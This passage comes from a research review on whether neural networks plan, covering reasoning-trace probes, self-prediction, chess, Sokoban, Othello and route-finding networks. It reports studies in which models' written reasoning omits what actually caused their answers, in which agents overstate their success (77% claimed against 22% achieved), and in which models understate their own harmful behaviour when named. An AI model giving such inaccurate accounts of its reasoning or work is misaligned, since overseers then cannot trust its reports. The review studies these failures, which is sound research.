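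That limitation matters in practice. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found that simple linear probes of single positions could barely predict the final answers of two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, while probes that combined many positions succeeded. (The probes that Xu and colleagues used were more flexible than linear ones, so they may have missed less.)

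Boppana and colleagues compared their probes' predictions of a model's final answer with those of a second language model that read only the written reasoning. On fairly easy questions that mostly required recall, the probes could often identify the answer almost as soon as the reasoning began, long before the second model could. On harder science questions, both kinds of prediction improved gradually. The researchers measured the mismatch by comparing how fast the two improved, with 0 meaning the same rate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on the easy questions and 0.012 on the hard ones. GPT-OSS scored 0.435 and 0.227, so even on hard questions its text matched its hidden states less closely than DeepSeek-R1's did.

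When the researchers stopped the reasoning as soon as the probe's confidence was high, the model used up to 80 per cent fewer tokens on the easy questions and up to 30 per cent fewer on the hard ones, with similar accuracy. Much of the reasoning on easy questions therefore came after the model's answer was in effect fixed. A coding agent's written reasons for running the tests could likewise come after the choice to run them.

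Written backtracking seems to reflect an internal change, though. The models changed course in writing almost only in responses where the probe's reading of the answer also shifted a lot. But Boppana and colleagues found inconsistent evidence on whether the two happened at the same moment. A hard question could cause both, so the pattern doesn't show that writing "wait" changed the answer.

### Search traces with the wrong contents

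A more direct way to find out whether the contents of a trace matter is to train models on traces with the wrong contents. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, did this with mazes on a 30 by 30 grid, which they solved with A*, a standard search program. A* gives each square n the score

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g is the number of steps from the start and h is the distance still to go if there were no walls. It repeatedly explores from the square with the lowest score until it reaches the goal. The researchers recorded each square it considered, with its two distances, and trained networks of about 380 million parameters to write such a record and then the path.

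A second group of networks learned from the same mazes and paths, but each search record came from a different maze. A third group learned to write only the path. The table gives the percentage of new mazes each network solved.

| Training mazes → test mazes | Path only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loops → no loops | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| No loops → caves | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 |
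| Random walls → random walls | – | 56.2 | 89.1 |
| Random walls → caves | – | 62.1 | 95.4 |

The networks trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid search of the maze they were solving, yet they usually solved mazes as well as the other networks or better. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths made accuracy and trace validity diverge further. The network trained on correct traces from mazes with random walls went from solving 56 per cent of such mazes to 89 per cent, while the share of its traces that were valid fell from 81 to 43 per cent.

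This is strong evidence that a trace can improve performance without being the search it appears to be, but it isn't evidence that the networks acted from habit. A network could compute the path in its hidden states while writing steps from an imaginary maze, since every extra token gives it another pass through the layers.

The results also don't show that a network trained on correct traces ignores them. When the network trained on mazes without loops solved a new maze of that kind, its trace was valid 98 per cent of the time, under a check that rejects any trace with an illegal step. In a smaller experiment, swapping only some of the traces made the network less accurate, and accuracy recovered as the share of swapped traces rose further. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than correctness, and *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking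 Traces!* (2025) makes a similar suggestion. But the initial drop would also be expected if the networks had relied on the correct traces and the swaps made the traces unreliable.

The strongest evidence that the form of the reasoning does matter comes from the arithmetic game Countdown. Gandhi and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with the same reinforcement learning. Both started with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60 per cent and Llama only about 30. Before this training, Qwen already checked its results and backtracked often, while Llama rarely did either. When the researchers trained Llama on examples of backtracking and similar strategies before the reinforcement learning, it improved at least as much as Qwen.

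Longer responses alone don't explain the gain. Llama stayed at about 30 to 35 per cent when the examples contained an empty chain of thought or the same amount of meaningless filler. The evidence is better for backtracking than for setting subgoals, because every set of strategies the researchers tested included backtracking. When they taught Llama all the strategies together, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and checking but made Llama set subgoals and work backwards from the target less often.

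Examples that ended in wrong answers helped Llama just as much as correct ones. This resembles the maze result, but the wrong solutions still addressed the puzzle in the prompt, so Llama could learn from them to try a combination, compare the result and go back. A model can't learn anything similar about the maze it is solving from a swapped trace. The two experiments are compatible if some models use the results they write down while others use the writing mainly as extra computation.

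Even useful backtracking need not involve much foresight. A model can try combinations in a fixed order, comparing each result with the target until one matches. Later in training, Qwen stopped writing out these comparisons and just tried solutions until it found the right one, so at least part of the comparison must have moved into its hidden states. Extended reasoning may also help only on certain tasks, since it had mixed effects on models that were following an outdated rule in rock-paper-scissors.

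### Causes that the reasoning leaves out

A model's written reasoning can contribute to its answer and still omit something that determined it. Researchers often test for this by adding a cue to a question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model answers B with the remark and C without it, the remark changed the answer, so a faithful explanation should mention it.

Reasoning models do better on such tests than ordinary models, but they are still sometimes unfaithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training. That comparison used only cues that suggested which answer the user preferred. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models without planting any cues and also found reasoning models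 more faithful, but not entirely so. An unfaithful model might answer "yes" both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked whether it is shorter, with a different argument each time.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, extended the method to real conversations by having an AI investigator edit prompts and measure how the responses changed. In one conversation, the user's program contained a function that returned a random number from 2 to 11. Gemma 3 27B described the range wrongly in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30. The familiar names had apparently triggered a familiar interpretation, as the wording of a famous riddle can trigger its usual answer.

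Gemma answered without written reasoning in that case. In reasoning models, the same method revealed many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict from the visible chain of thought, including some cases of unfaithful reasoning. So an agent may write that it ran the tests to avoid a failed build when it ran them because of a file name it never mentions.

However, whether an agent's written reasoning is faithful is a separate question from whether the agent planned. An agent that writes "I usually run the tests at this point" could be faithfully describing a habit, and an agent that planned carefully might describe its planning poorly.

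### Models that predict their own answers

Rosen's definition also covers systems that contain a predictive model of themselves. A language model might have one if it can say how it would respond to a question without first answering it. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Looking Inward*, using models that are now largely outdated. For example, they asked a model what the second character of its response would be if it had to continue "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would write "Fuji", the right prediction is "u".

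Before any special training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as accurately as always guessing the most common answer would. The researchers then trained each model on up to 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained a second model on examples of the first model's behaviour. On new tasks, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, compared with 31.8 per cent for GPT-4o predicting Llama. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama did, at 49.4 per cent compared with 36.6 per cent.

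Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts a property of its own response by simulating the response internally and then working out the property. In support of this, they trained GPT-4o on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which changed its behaviour, but gave it no new questions about itself. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent.

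The ability was narrow. The models couldn't predict features of long responses, such as the name of a story's main character. Llama was also no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would change an answer when the user asked "Are you sure?". Llama was right 74.5 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 76.5 per cent.

Later researchers questioned whether even the successful predictions required privileged access, meaning information about itself that a model can get more easily than an outsider can. A model's predictions may fit its own behaviour best only because no other model resembles it as closely. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore included very similar models among the 21 open models they tested, such as networks of the same design trained from different random starting weights. They asked each model which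 of two sentences was more grammatical, then compared its answers with the probabilities that it and the other models gave to the sentences. Its answers matched its own probabilities no better than similarity alone would predict. But these models had not been trained to predict their own behaviour, and as *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) points out, the conclusion rests on failing to find an effect.

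In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) compare some apparent self-knowledge to learning that one has a fever from a thermometer, which anyone else in the room could also read. They had four models write a sentence and say whether their temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks tokens, was high or low. The models nearly always said "high" after writing a deliberately crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one. The models judged their own temperature no better than other models did.

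Later results are mixed. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models learned to explain their own internal processes better than other models could, even when the other models were more capable. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanations of its answers were more useful for predicting its behaviour than explanations from other models. This held for Gemma 3 models, which don't reason in writing before answering, so access to a private chain of thought can't fully explain this advantage. But *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found no consistent advantage for self-explanation when Llama and Qwen explained themselves and each other.

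*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a way to reconcile some of these findings. A model may predict itself better because it uses the same learned concepts to predict and to act, without observing its own processing. This would fit the internal simulation that Binder and colleagues propose and explain why the advantage appears mainly when a model predicts a single short response.

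Predicting general tendencies appears to be much harder. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, how often they would do things such as give up a correct answer under pressure. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions correlated at 0.04 with their behaviour. The correlation rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. The same models' answers about "capable AI agents in general" were a better predictor of their behaviour, at 0.28, and the average of what other models said about themselves was better still, at 0.35.

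The newest models had no detectable advantage at this. Naming the model in the question had one clear effect, which was to lower its estimates of its own harmful behaviour. Most of what the models said about themselves therefore seems to come from general knowledge about AI assistants. That knowledge could still count as a self-model in Rosen's sense, since he set aside where a model comes from and whether it is accurate. But the prediction would also have to affect what the system does, and asking a model to describe its own behaviour can't show whether it does.

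### Agents that predict their own success

An agent's estimate of its own chance of success is more closely tied to its choices. Suppose that running the tests takes 20 minutes and a broken commit takes an hour to repair. Testing first saves time on average if the chance of a fault is above one in three. An agent that puts its chance of success at 77 per cent would skip the tests. If its true chance is 22 per cent, it will then spend about 47 minutes on repairs on average.

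In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini agent that had just finished its tasks gave itself an average 77 per cent chance of having succeeded, but only 22 per cent of the attempts had. Estimates tended to be most accurate when the prompt told the agent to look for bugs in the work. Because the agent's estimate depended partly on how the researchers framed the question, it is less likely that the estimate came from a fixed internal measure of success.

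In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found that every model they tested was overconfident, although most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would complete and which they would fail. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through tasks with many steps. Reasoning models did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse.

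The models made roughly rational decisions given their own estimates, but they chose badly because the estimates were too high. Under Rosen's definition, a system with an inaccurate model of itself should behave this way. However, a general optimism learned in training could also have produced both the estimates and the choices.

Barkan and colleagues also had the models experience failure within the conversation. Some became less overconfident and made significantly better decisions, while others did not. In the models that improved, predictions and behaviour changed together, which is better evidence that they used the predictions. But failures can also make a model cautious without the model estimating its chances of success, just as a losing streak can make a model-free learner switch actions.

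## Networks trained on games and routes

It is hard to check whether a coding agent has an accurate predictive model, because nobody can fully describe the software, the user and the computer that the model would have to cover. Researchers do know the exact rules of chess and the exact layout of Manhattan's streets, so they have looked for planning in small networks that learned a single game or task. These are not deployed language models, and most have never processed a sentence. Studying them can show that training sometimes produces planning and sometimes produces good results without it, but not which happened in a particular language model. Most share the basic design of language models, though, so the same probes and interventions work on both.

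### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine built around a neural network, normally combines its network with a separate program that tries out sequences of moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without that program. The network assigns a probability to every legal move in a single pass through its 15 layers. Playing this way, it reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It might be looking ahead internally, or it might be recognising patterns in which a certain move is usually good.

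In one of the puzzles, White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to capture the knight with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The network has a separate hidden state for each square, so if it looks ahead to the rook's move, the hidden state for h4 might contain information about that move.

To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a slightly altered board for each puzzle. They chose changes that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected that of a weaker network, so that the difference would matter mainly to a player that looked ahead. They then ran Leela on the original board and replaced the hidden state of one square, at one layer, with its counterpart from the altered board. When they did this at layer 10 for the square where White's second move would land (h4 in the example), the right first move became much less likely, with an average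 effect equivalent to a fall from 50 to 13 per cent. Apart from the altered square and the square where the first move lands, the most influential remaining square had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50 to only about 37 per cent.

In later layers, the important information was on the first move's square instead. Leela's layers use numerical weights to control how much information passes from one square to another, and one of these weights often carried information from the later move's square to the first move's. Setting that one weight to zero, out of about 1.5 million, had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50 to 18 per cent in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe given the square where the first move lands could also identify White's second move 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network.

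Leela also seems to compute what the later move would achieve. Some parts of the network pass information mainly between squares a rook could move between, and others do the same for knights or bishops. When the later move was a rook move, the researchers stopped the rook parts from passing information from the square where the rook would land. Such blocking greatly reduced the probability of the right first move in 60 per cent of the puzzles with longer solutions, while blocking the parts for other pieces had little effect.

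This is good evidence that Leela's choices depend on a representation of a later move, at least in difficult positions. Jenner and colleagues kept only the puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not, about 22,500 of 900,000, and they do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. They also examined only one sequence of moves per puzzle, so they could not tell whether Leela compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that Leela considers several sequences and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, counting both players' moves, but that this behavior varies greatly from position to position.

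### A solution found and then overridden

A network can find a move by looking ahead and still not choose it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) converted Leela's hidden states after each layer into move probabilities, as if the network had stopped there. In many puzzles that Leela failed, an intermediate layer had favoured the right move. The researchers repeated the earlier tests on 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles. The later move's square still had an unusually large influence, and a probe could identify the later move up to 79 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent in puzzles that Leela solved.

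Most of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68 per cent of these puzzles Leela chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play had overridden the solution. To test this, they added a vector to the hidden states near the end of the network, which made Leela give less weight to the opponent's threats. Leela then solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, its success rate rose from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent, although it failed some that it had solved before.

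The vector may sometimes have helped without restoring a solution that Leela had already found. In the general set, it led Leela to solve 62 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, but also 34 per cent of those that no layer had solved. Winning moves in puzzles are often aggressive, so anything that makes Leela more aggressive should help it solve some puzzles. The larger effect on forgotten puzzles still suggests that an existing solution was often competing with the preference for safety.

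This competition resembles one between planning and habit, since safe moves are usually good ones in ordinary games. But the preference for safe moves could also be a learned estimate of which positions are good. Leela's training procedure would not have favoured that preference in these puzzles. When the researchers ran the search program that supplied Leela's training targets, it put an average of 93 per cent of the weight on the right move. Leela's failures therefore resemble Gemma 2's when it calculated the best button and pressed another. They show that researchers who find a plan inside a network can't assume that the network will follow it.

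### Planning after model-free training

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced an agent that learned the game by model-free reinforcement learning, with no built-in component for predicting what an action would do. The agent played very well, and it did better still when it had extra time to compute before acting, as Taufeeque and colleagues also found. Complicated rules of thumb might explain both results, so Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside an agent of this kind.

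Researchers trained probes to predict, for every square of the 8 by 8 board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, if at all, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Probes given the agent's hidden states did far better than probes given only the board.

The readings, drawn as arrows, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The agent performs three rounds of computation before each move. Over these rounds, several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The agent could also revise its routes. In one level, it first represented a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. In another, it changed which target a box would go to.

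Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation. The extra computation made the routes read by the probes match the agent's later moves more closely. It also helped the agent solve more levels, which suggests that the agent was improving its plan. The closer match alone could have meant that it was only settling on a plan, good or bad. During training, the benefit from extra time appeared at about the same time as representations of the routes that the probes could read.

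Interventions provide the strongest evidence that the agent used these routes. The researchers built levels with a short and a long path, and the agent normally took the short one. They then added vectors to its hidden states to mark the squares on the short path as ones the agent would never enter, and to point it towards the long path. The agent solved the level by the long path in 90 to 99 per cent of attempts, depending on the layer they changed. Random vectors of similar size had this effect about 30 per cent of the time. In a similar test with short and long routes for a box, the success rate was 56 to 81 per cent, compared with 4 to 32 per cent for random vectors.

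These interventions show more than the ones on Leela's hidden states for individual squares, which made the right move less likely but did not direct Leela to a particular alternative. The Sokoban agent carried out the plan that the researchers inserted into its representation. The evidence that it evaluates plans is weaker, because it comes mainly from examples in which the agent appeared to notice a bad route and replace it.

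The Sokoban agent was trained by a model-free method, but when it plays, it represents where its actions will take the boxes and acts on that representation. This is much closer to model-based control than to choosing by a stored value. The result does not show that any language model has learned to plan this way.

The agent's design may have made planning unusually easy to learn, because its hidden states are laid out like the board and it repeats the same computation several times before each move. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a network of a different design and in an agent trained on a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

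### The board behind a list of moves

A network can model the present state without using that model to look ahead. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, which Kenneth Li and colleagues described in 2023. They trained a small network to predict the next move in games of the board game Othello, written as lists of squares. The network never saw a board, but probes could read the positions of the pieces from its hidden states. When the researchers changed the hidden states to represent a different position, the network predicted moves that were legal in that position, which shows that it used its representation of the board. It did not have to plan, because the pieces on the board determine which moves are legal.

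How well such a network represents the board depends on the games it learned from. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, retested two of Li's networks, one trained on championship games and the other on artificially generated games. Both did well on the usual tests, which check whether the predicted moves are legal and whether a probe can read the board. Vafa and colleagues also compared different openings that lead to the same position, and so allow the same legal continuations. The network trained on artificial games usually treated such openings as equivalent, but the one trained on championship games usually did not. The championship network also failed as soon as the researchers replaced some of its moves with other legal ones, while the other network still produced nearly perfect games.

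A network may also represent only as much of the board as its training task requires. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) further trained other Othello networks to write out the whole board. The resulting boards often contained mistakes, but the legal moves on them frequently matched those on the real board. Different positions can allow the same next moves, and a network that only has to predict a legal move gains little from telling such positions apart.

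### Accurate directions and an incoherent map

Nearly perfect next-step predictions are weak evidence of a complete predictive model. Vafa and colleagues' 2024 paper gives an extreme example, in which two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, until every column is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

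Their main experiment used routes between the pick-up and drop-off points of taxi rides in Manhattan. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" and "east". One network learned from shortest routes, a second from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random walks through the streets. For new trips, at least 96 per cent of each network's routes were possible. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97 per cent of the time, and a probe could identify the current intersection from its hidden states in 91 per cent of cases.

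But when two different routes led to the same intersection on the way to the same destination, the networks often disagreed about which directions could come next. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 on this test and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50. The researchers then drew a street map from the routes that the random-walk network produced, and it contained streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. Occasional errors could not explain this, because correct routes with random errors added at the same rate gave a map much closer to the real one.

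To test whether this affected the networks' directions, the researchers replaced some of the turns with other possible turns, chosen at random, and let the networks continue. The destination could still be reached after every replacement. The table shows the percentage of routes that remained valid.

| Turns replaced | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
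| Shortest routes with altered street lengths | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

The networks trained on shortest routes learned to produce long and efficient routes, but unlike a driver with a map, they mostly could not plan a new one after a wrong turn, so they depended heavily on familiar sequences. They also lack the broad competence assumed by the theorem that capable agents contain a predictive model.

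The network trained on random walks handled detours much better, presumably because its examples included many roundabout routes and so resembled what follows a detour. It also had far more training examples than the others. Its larger size alone doesn't explain the result, because the network trained on altered street lengths was just as large and failed. The random-walk network's success also complicates the argument from the drawn map, because it shows that a network can recover from most detours even when the routes it produces don't fit together into one coherent map.

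Vafa and colleagues found a similar inconsistency when they gave eight language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two different sets of clues left the same seating arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues would be consistent with those arrangements. This is evidence that a model can solve a puzzle without keeping a coherent record of its state. The models tested are now old, so it isn't evidence that current models fail in the same way.

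### Orbits without a law of gravity

In their 2025 paper, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts planetary orbits learns the physics behind them. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on simulated positions of planets in ten million solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect. They then gave it further training to output the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

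F = G·m₁·m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that predicted orbits by computing with these quantities should learn this task easily.

The network predicted forces poorly. The researchers used a program to search for the formula that best described the predicted forces in each of five sets of solar systems, and it found a different formula each time. In one set the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, distances and speeds, the same program recovered Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network relied on rules of thumb that worked for particular tasks rather than on one general law.

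The force test may be partly unfair to the network. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, and the simulation left out the planets' pull on each other. The positions therefore reveal very little about a planet's mass, which the network would need to calculate the force. The comparison model was given the masses. But missing masses don't explain why three of the five formulas left out distance, which the network could have worked out from the positions.

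The researchers also tested the network on 100 other quantities calculated from the masses, relative positions and speeds. It tended to give similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. Both tests depend on what the network learns from further training, so they show that it did not readily reuse Newtonian quantities for new tasks, but they are less direct evidence about how it predicted the orbits. A network could predict an orbit from its shape, as Kepler did before Newton. Its predictive model would then work for positions but not for forces.

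### Working out the route before the decision

The networks described so far either represented future steps when they chose or relied on regularities in familiar sequences. *From Memories to Maps* (Fang and Rajan, 2025) describes small networks that learned to navigate in a way that fits neither description well. They were trained on many environments to choose the best next step from a record of another agent's exploration. Each new environment used unfamiliar codes for its locations, and the network's weights stayed fixed, so it had to infer the layout and the position of the reward from the record.

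One kind of environment was an open 5 by 5 grid. Given a record that included the reward just once, the network usually went almost straight to the reward. In over 60 per cent of tests, it took shortcuts that did not appear in the record, while random movement would do so in 2 per cent. The other kind was a 127-location maze that branched in two at each junction.

Fang and Rajan first looked for the stored values that a model-free learner would use. In the branching maze, probes could decode a location's value only within two or three steps of the reward, too short a range to guide the network through the maze. In the grid, the decoded values matched straight-line distance to the reward better than the number of steps needed to reach it.

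The researchers then looked for step-by-step planning. A network that traces a path when it chooses a step should need information about the locations between its current position and the reward. But this network made little use of the records of those locations, and it still chose correctly when the researchers blocked its access to them during the choice.

The hidden states suggested two other strategies. In the grid, the network arranged the locations by their position in space, calculated the direction of the reward and stepped that way. In the branching maze, it linked steps backwards from the reward while reading the record, and marked those on the path from the entrance to the reward. When it had to choose, it checked whether its location was on the marked path. If so, it followed the stored direction, and if not, it went back towards the entrance.

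Fang and Rajan conclude that these strategies lie outside the usual division into model-free and model-based control. Whether they do depends on when planning has to happen. The maze network worked out a route in advance, from what it had read about the effects of actions, and did not simulate one at the moment of choice. Dyna-Q also does its simulation in advance, though it stores the results as action values. The grid strategy has less in common with planning, because a network can head towards a goal without predicting the result of any step.

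Changing the maze or grid after the network has read the record could separate these possibilities. If the network were told that the reward had moved to another branch of the maze, the marks would point the wrong way, and it would have to work out a new path from the recorded steps. In the grid, a wall between the network and the reward would force it to find a way around instead of heading straight there. A language model that reads a long project description before receiving its task is in a similar position, because its earlier hidden states can hold conclusions that fit only the goal it had at the time.

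## Reading future output from hidden states

Future output is an obvious target for a probe trained on a deployed language model's hidden states. Researchers can observe that output by letting the model continue, whereas they have no board or street map to check the hidden states against.

The researchers run the model on many prompts and save the hidden state at a chosen position, for example the end of each prompt. They then let the model continue and record a property of the continuation, such as its second token, its length, or whether an agent ran the tests. They train the probe on part of the data to predict this property from the saved hidden states, then test it on the rest.

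The probe's accuracy means little unless it is compared with how well the same property can be guessed without the hidden state. If an agent runs the tests in 80 per cent of sessions, always guessing that it will run them is right 80 per cent of the time. Word frequencies give a similar baseline for single tokens, because some words are common and some often follow others, as "York" follows "New".

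A program that predicts the output from the prompt alone is a stronger baseline, because a request for an essay gets a longer answer than a request for the capital of France, whether or not the model has planned the answer. If the hidden state comes from the middle of an answer, the program should also get the text so far. Boppana and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they tested probes against a second language model that read the chain of thought.

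A baseline that uses only the text could predict a model's output as well as any probe if it were an exact copy of the model, because the model computes its hidden states from the text. A successful probe can still show that the model has already computed something that a simpler predictor has not computed from the same text.

### The next few tokens

The best-known early experiment, *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023), tested how much a single hidden state contains about the next four tokens. It used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. For example, GPT-J continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City", and the experiment tested whether the hidden state at "in" already contains "York" and "City".

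The researchers tried two linear probes, one that predicted the later token directly and one that predicted the final hidden state from which GPT-J would produce it. They also copied the hidden state into a run on an unrelated text, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", and checked whether GPT-J continued as it had after the original text. In another version, they replaced the unrelated text with a sequence of vectors trained to bring out the later tokens.

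The table shows how often each method's first choice matched GPT-J's own output, in per cent, at the layer where the method worked best.

| Method | Second token | Third token | Fourth token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying into a trained context | 48.4 | 43.7 | 46.9 |
| Copying into a fixed text | 20.8 | 30.0 | 36.5 |
| Linear probe for the final hidden state | 29.2 | 19.0 | 15.8 |
| Linear probe for the token | 27.5 | 19.4 | 14.7 |

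A baseline that used only counts of token pairs predicted the second token correctly 20.1 per cent of the time. The trained context more than doubled this accuracy, while the fixed text barely improved on it.

The copying results exaggerate how far ahead tokens can be predicted from one hidden state. In both copying methods, Pal and colleagues gave GPT-J the correct tokens in between, so its input already included the first three tokens when it predicted the fourth. This probably explains why accuracy with the fixed text rises with distance. The linear probes used only the hidden state, and their accuracy fell by almost half between the second and the fourth token. The researchers also tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which are likely to be easier than average.

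The later tokens were easiest to read from the middle layers, and the next token from the last layer. Accuracy depended heavily on the model's confidence. The best method got the second token right 95 per cent of the time when confidence was above 90 per cent, but only 26 per cent when it was below 30 per cent. The method did no better on multi-token names than on other text, so GPT-J's completion of names does not fully explain the results.

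Even so, a phrase that can be decoded from a hidden state may not have been planned. When GPT-J was given "Marty McFly from", some of its hidden states could be decoded as "Back to the Future". A model that has learned this title by repetition could write it with each word triggering the next, much as a person follows the steps of making tea. The hidden state would then identify the routine under way, and anyone who knows that routine could predict the remaining words.

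### A paragraph and a whole answer

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* describes an experiment in which Pochinkov tried to decode the topic of a new paragraph from models' hidden states just before the paragraph began. His method resembled the copying in *Future Lens*, in which a model helps decode its own hidden states. Hidden states at the line break before the new paragraph contained much more information about its topic than those in the preceding paragraph. They seemed to add information about the next five to ten tokens or so, beyond what a model could infer without them, and there was little sign of a plan for the whole document.

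A model needs some idea of the topic to choose the first word of a paragraph, so the topic should be readable from the hidden state at the line break even if the model prepared nothing further. In Wu and colleagues' terms, this could be a breadcrumb rather than pre-caching. Much of the topic may also be predictable from the preceding text. If an essay has promised to discuss three causes of a war and has covered two, a reader can guess that the next paragraph will discuss the third.

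Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, went further and tried to predict properties of an entire response before the model had written any of it. They trained small probes on the hidden states of prompts in four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and in the versions of those models without instruction training. The probes predicted six properties:

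- the length of the response in tokens
- the number of steps in the solution to a mathematics problem
- which animal the model would introduce into a story
- which option it would pick in a multiple-choice question after explaining its reasons
- whether its answer to a difficult question would be correct
- whether its verdict on a factual claim would be right

The predicted lengths and numbers of steps correlated strongly with the real ones for the instruction-trained models, and less strongly for the other versions. The probes predicted the remaining four properties better than random guessing in both kinds of model. They also worked, though less accurately, when the researchers trained them on one set of prompts and tested them on another set for the same task, such as a different collection of mathematics problems.

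Dong and colleagues conclude that models plan at least part of their response as soon as they have read the prompt. But random guessing is a weak baseline, because a reader could predict most of these properties from the question. In one of their multiple-choice questions, Sammy wanted to go where the people were, and the options for where he might go include a race track, the desert and "populated areas". A hidden state that represents the meaning of the question will already point to "populated areas", whether or not the model has begun to prepare its answer. Similarly, a problem with many quantities usually takes more steps, and an obscure medical question is more likely to get a wrong answer. Success on a second collection of problems does not rule out this explanation, because harder problems need longer solutions in both collections.

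The researchers also compared models of up to 72 billion parameters on response length and the choice of animal. Within each family, the probes did better on larger models, but across families, model size did not predict how well the probes did. A larger model may plan more, or it may represent the prompt better and choose more predictably.

The researchers applied their probes for the choice of animal and the correctness of answers at later positions in the response to see how the information changed. Accuracy was high at the start, dropped in the middle and recovered towards the end. They interpret this as an overall plan, followed by attention to local wording and then renewed clarity about the goal. But they had trained these probes on the prompt, so accuracy could have dropped just because the model stores the same information differently once it is writing. One would also expect accuracy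 to recover as the text reveals more of the answer.

The models were much worse than the probes at predicting their own responses. When asked how many tokens their answers would have, the models without instruction training gave estimates almost uncorrelated with the real lengths, and most of the others did only slightly better. Dong and colleagues take this to mean that models contain more information about their plans than they can report. But the comparison favours the probes, which were trained on many measured responses. The models had at most a few examples and had to answer in tokens, a unit they rarely have to count. The researchers also compared each estimate with a response from a separate run, where the prompt did not ask for an estimate. Binder and colleagues' models also predicted their own behaviour poorly until they were trained to do it, so the models here may have the information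 but be unable to report it without training.

### From readable to planned

Hanna and Ameisen give an example in which a probe could read a model's future output from its hidden states even though the model doesn't plan. Suppose a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many future tokens from a single hidden state, because the current number determines all the later ones. But the model only has to add two at each step. It doesn't need to represent 20 when it writes 4, and no later number affects its choice of an earlier one.

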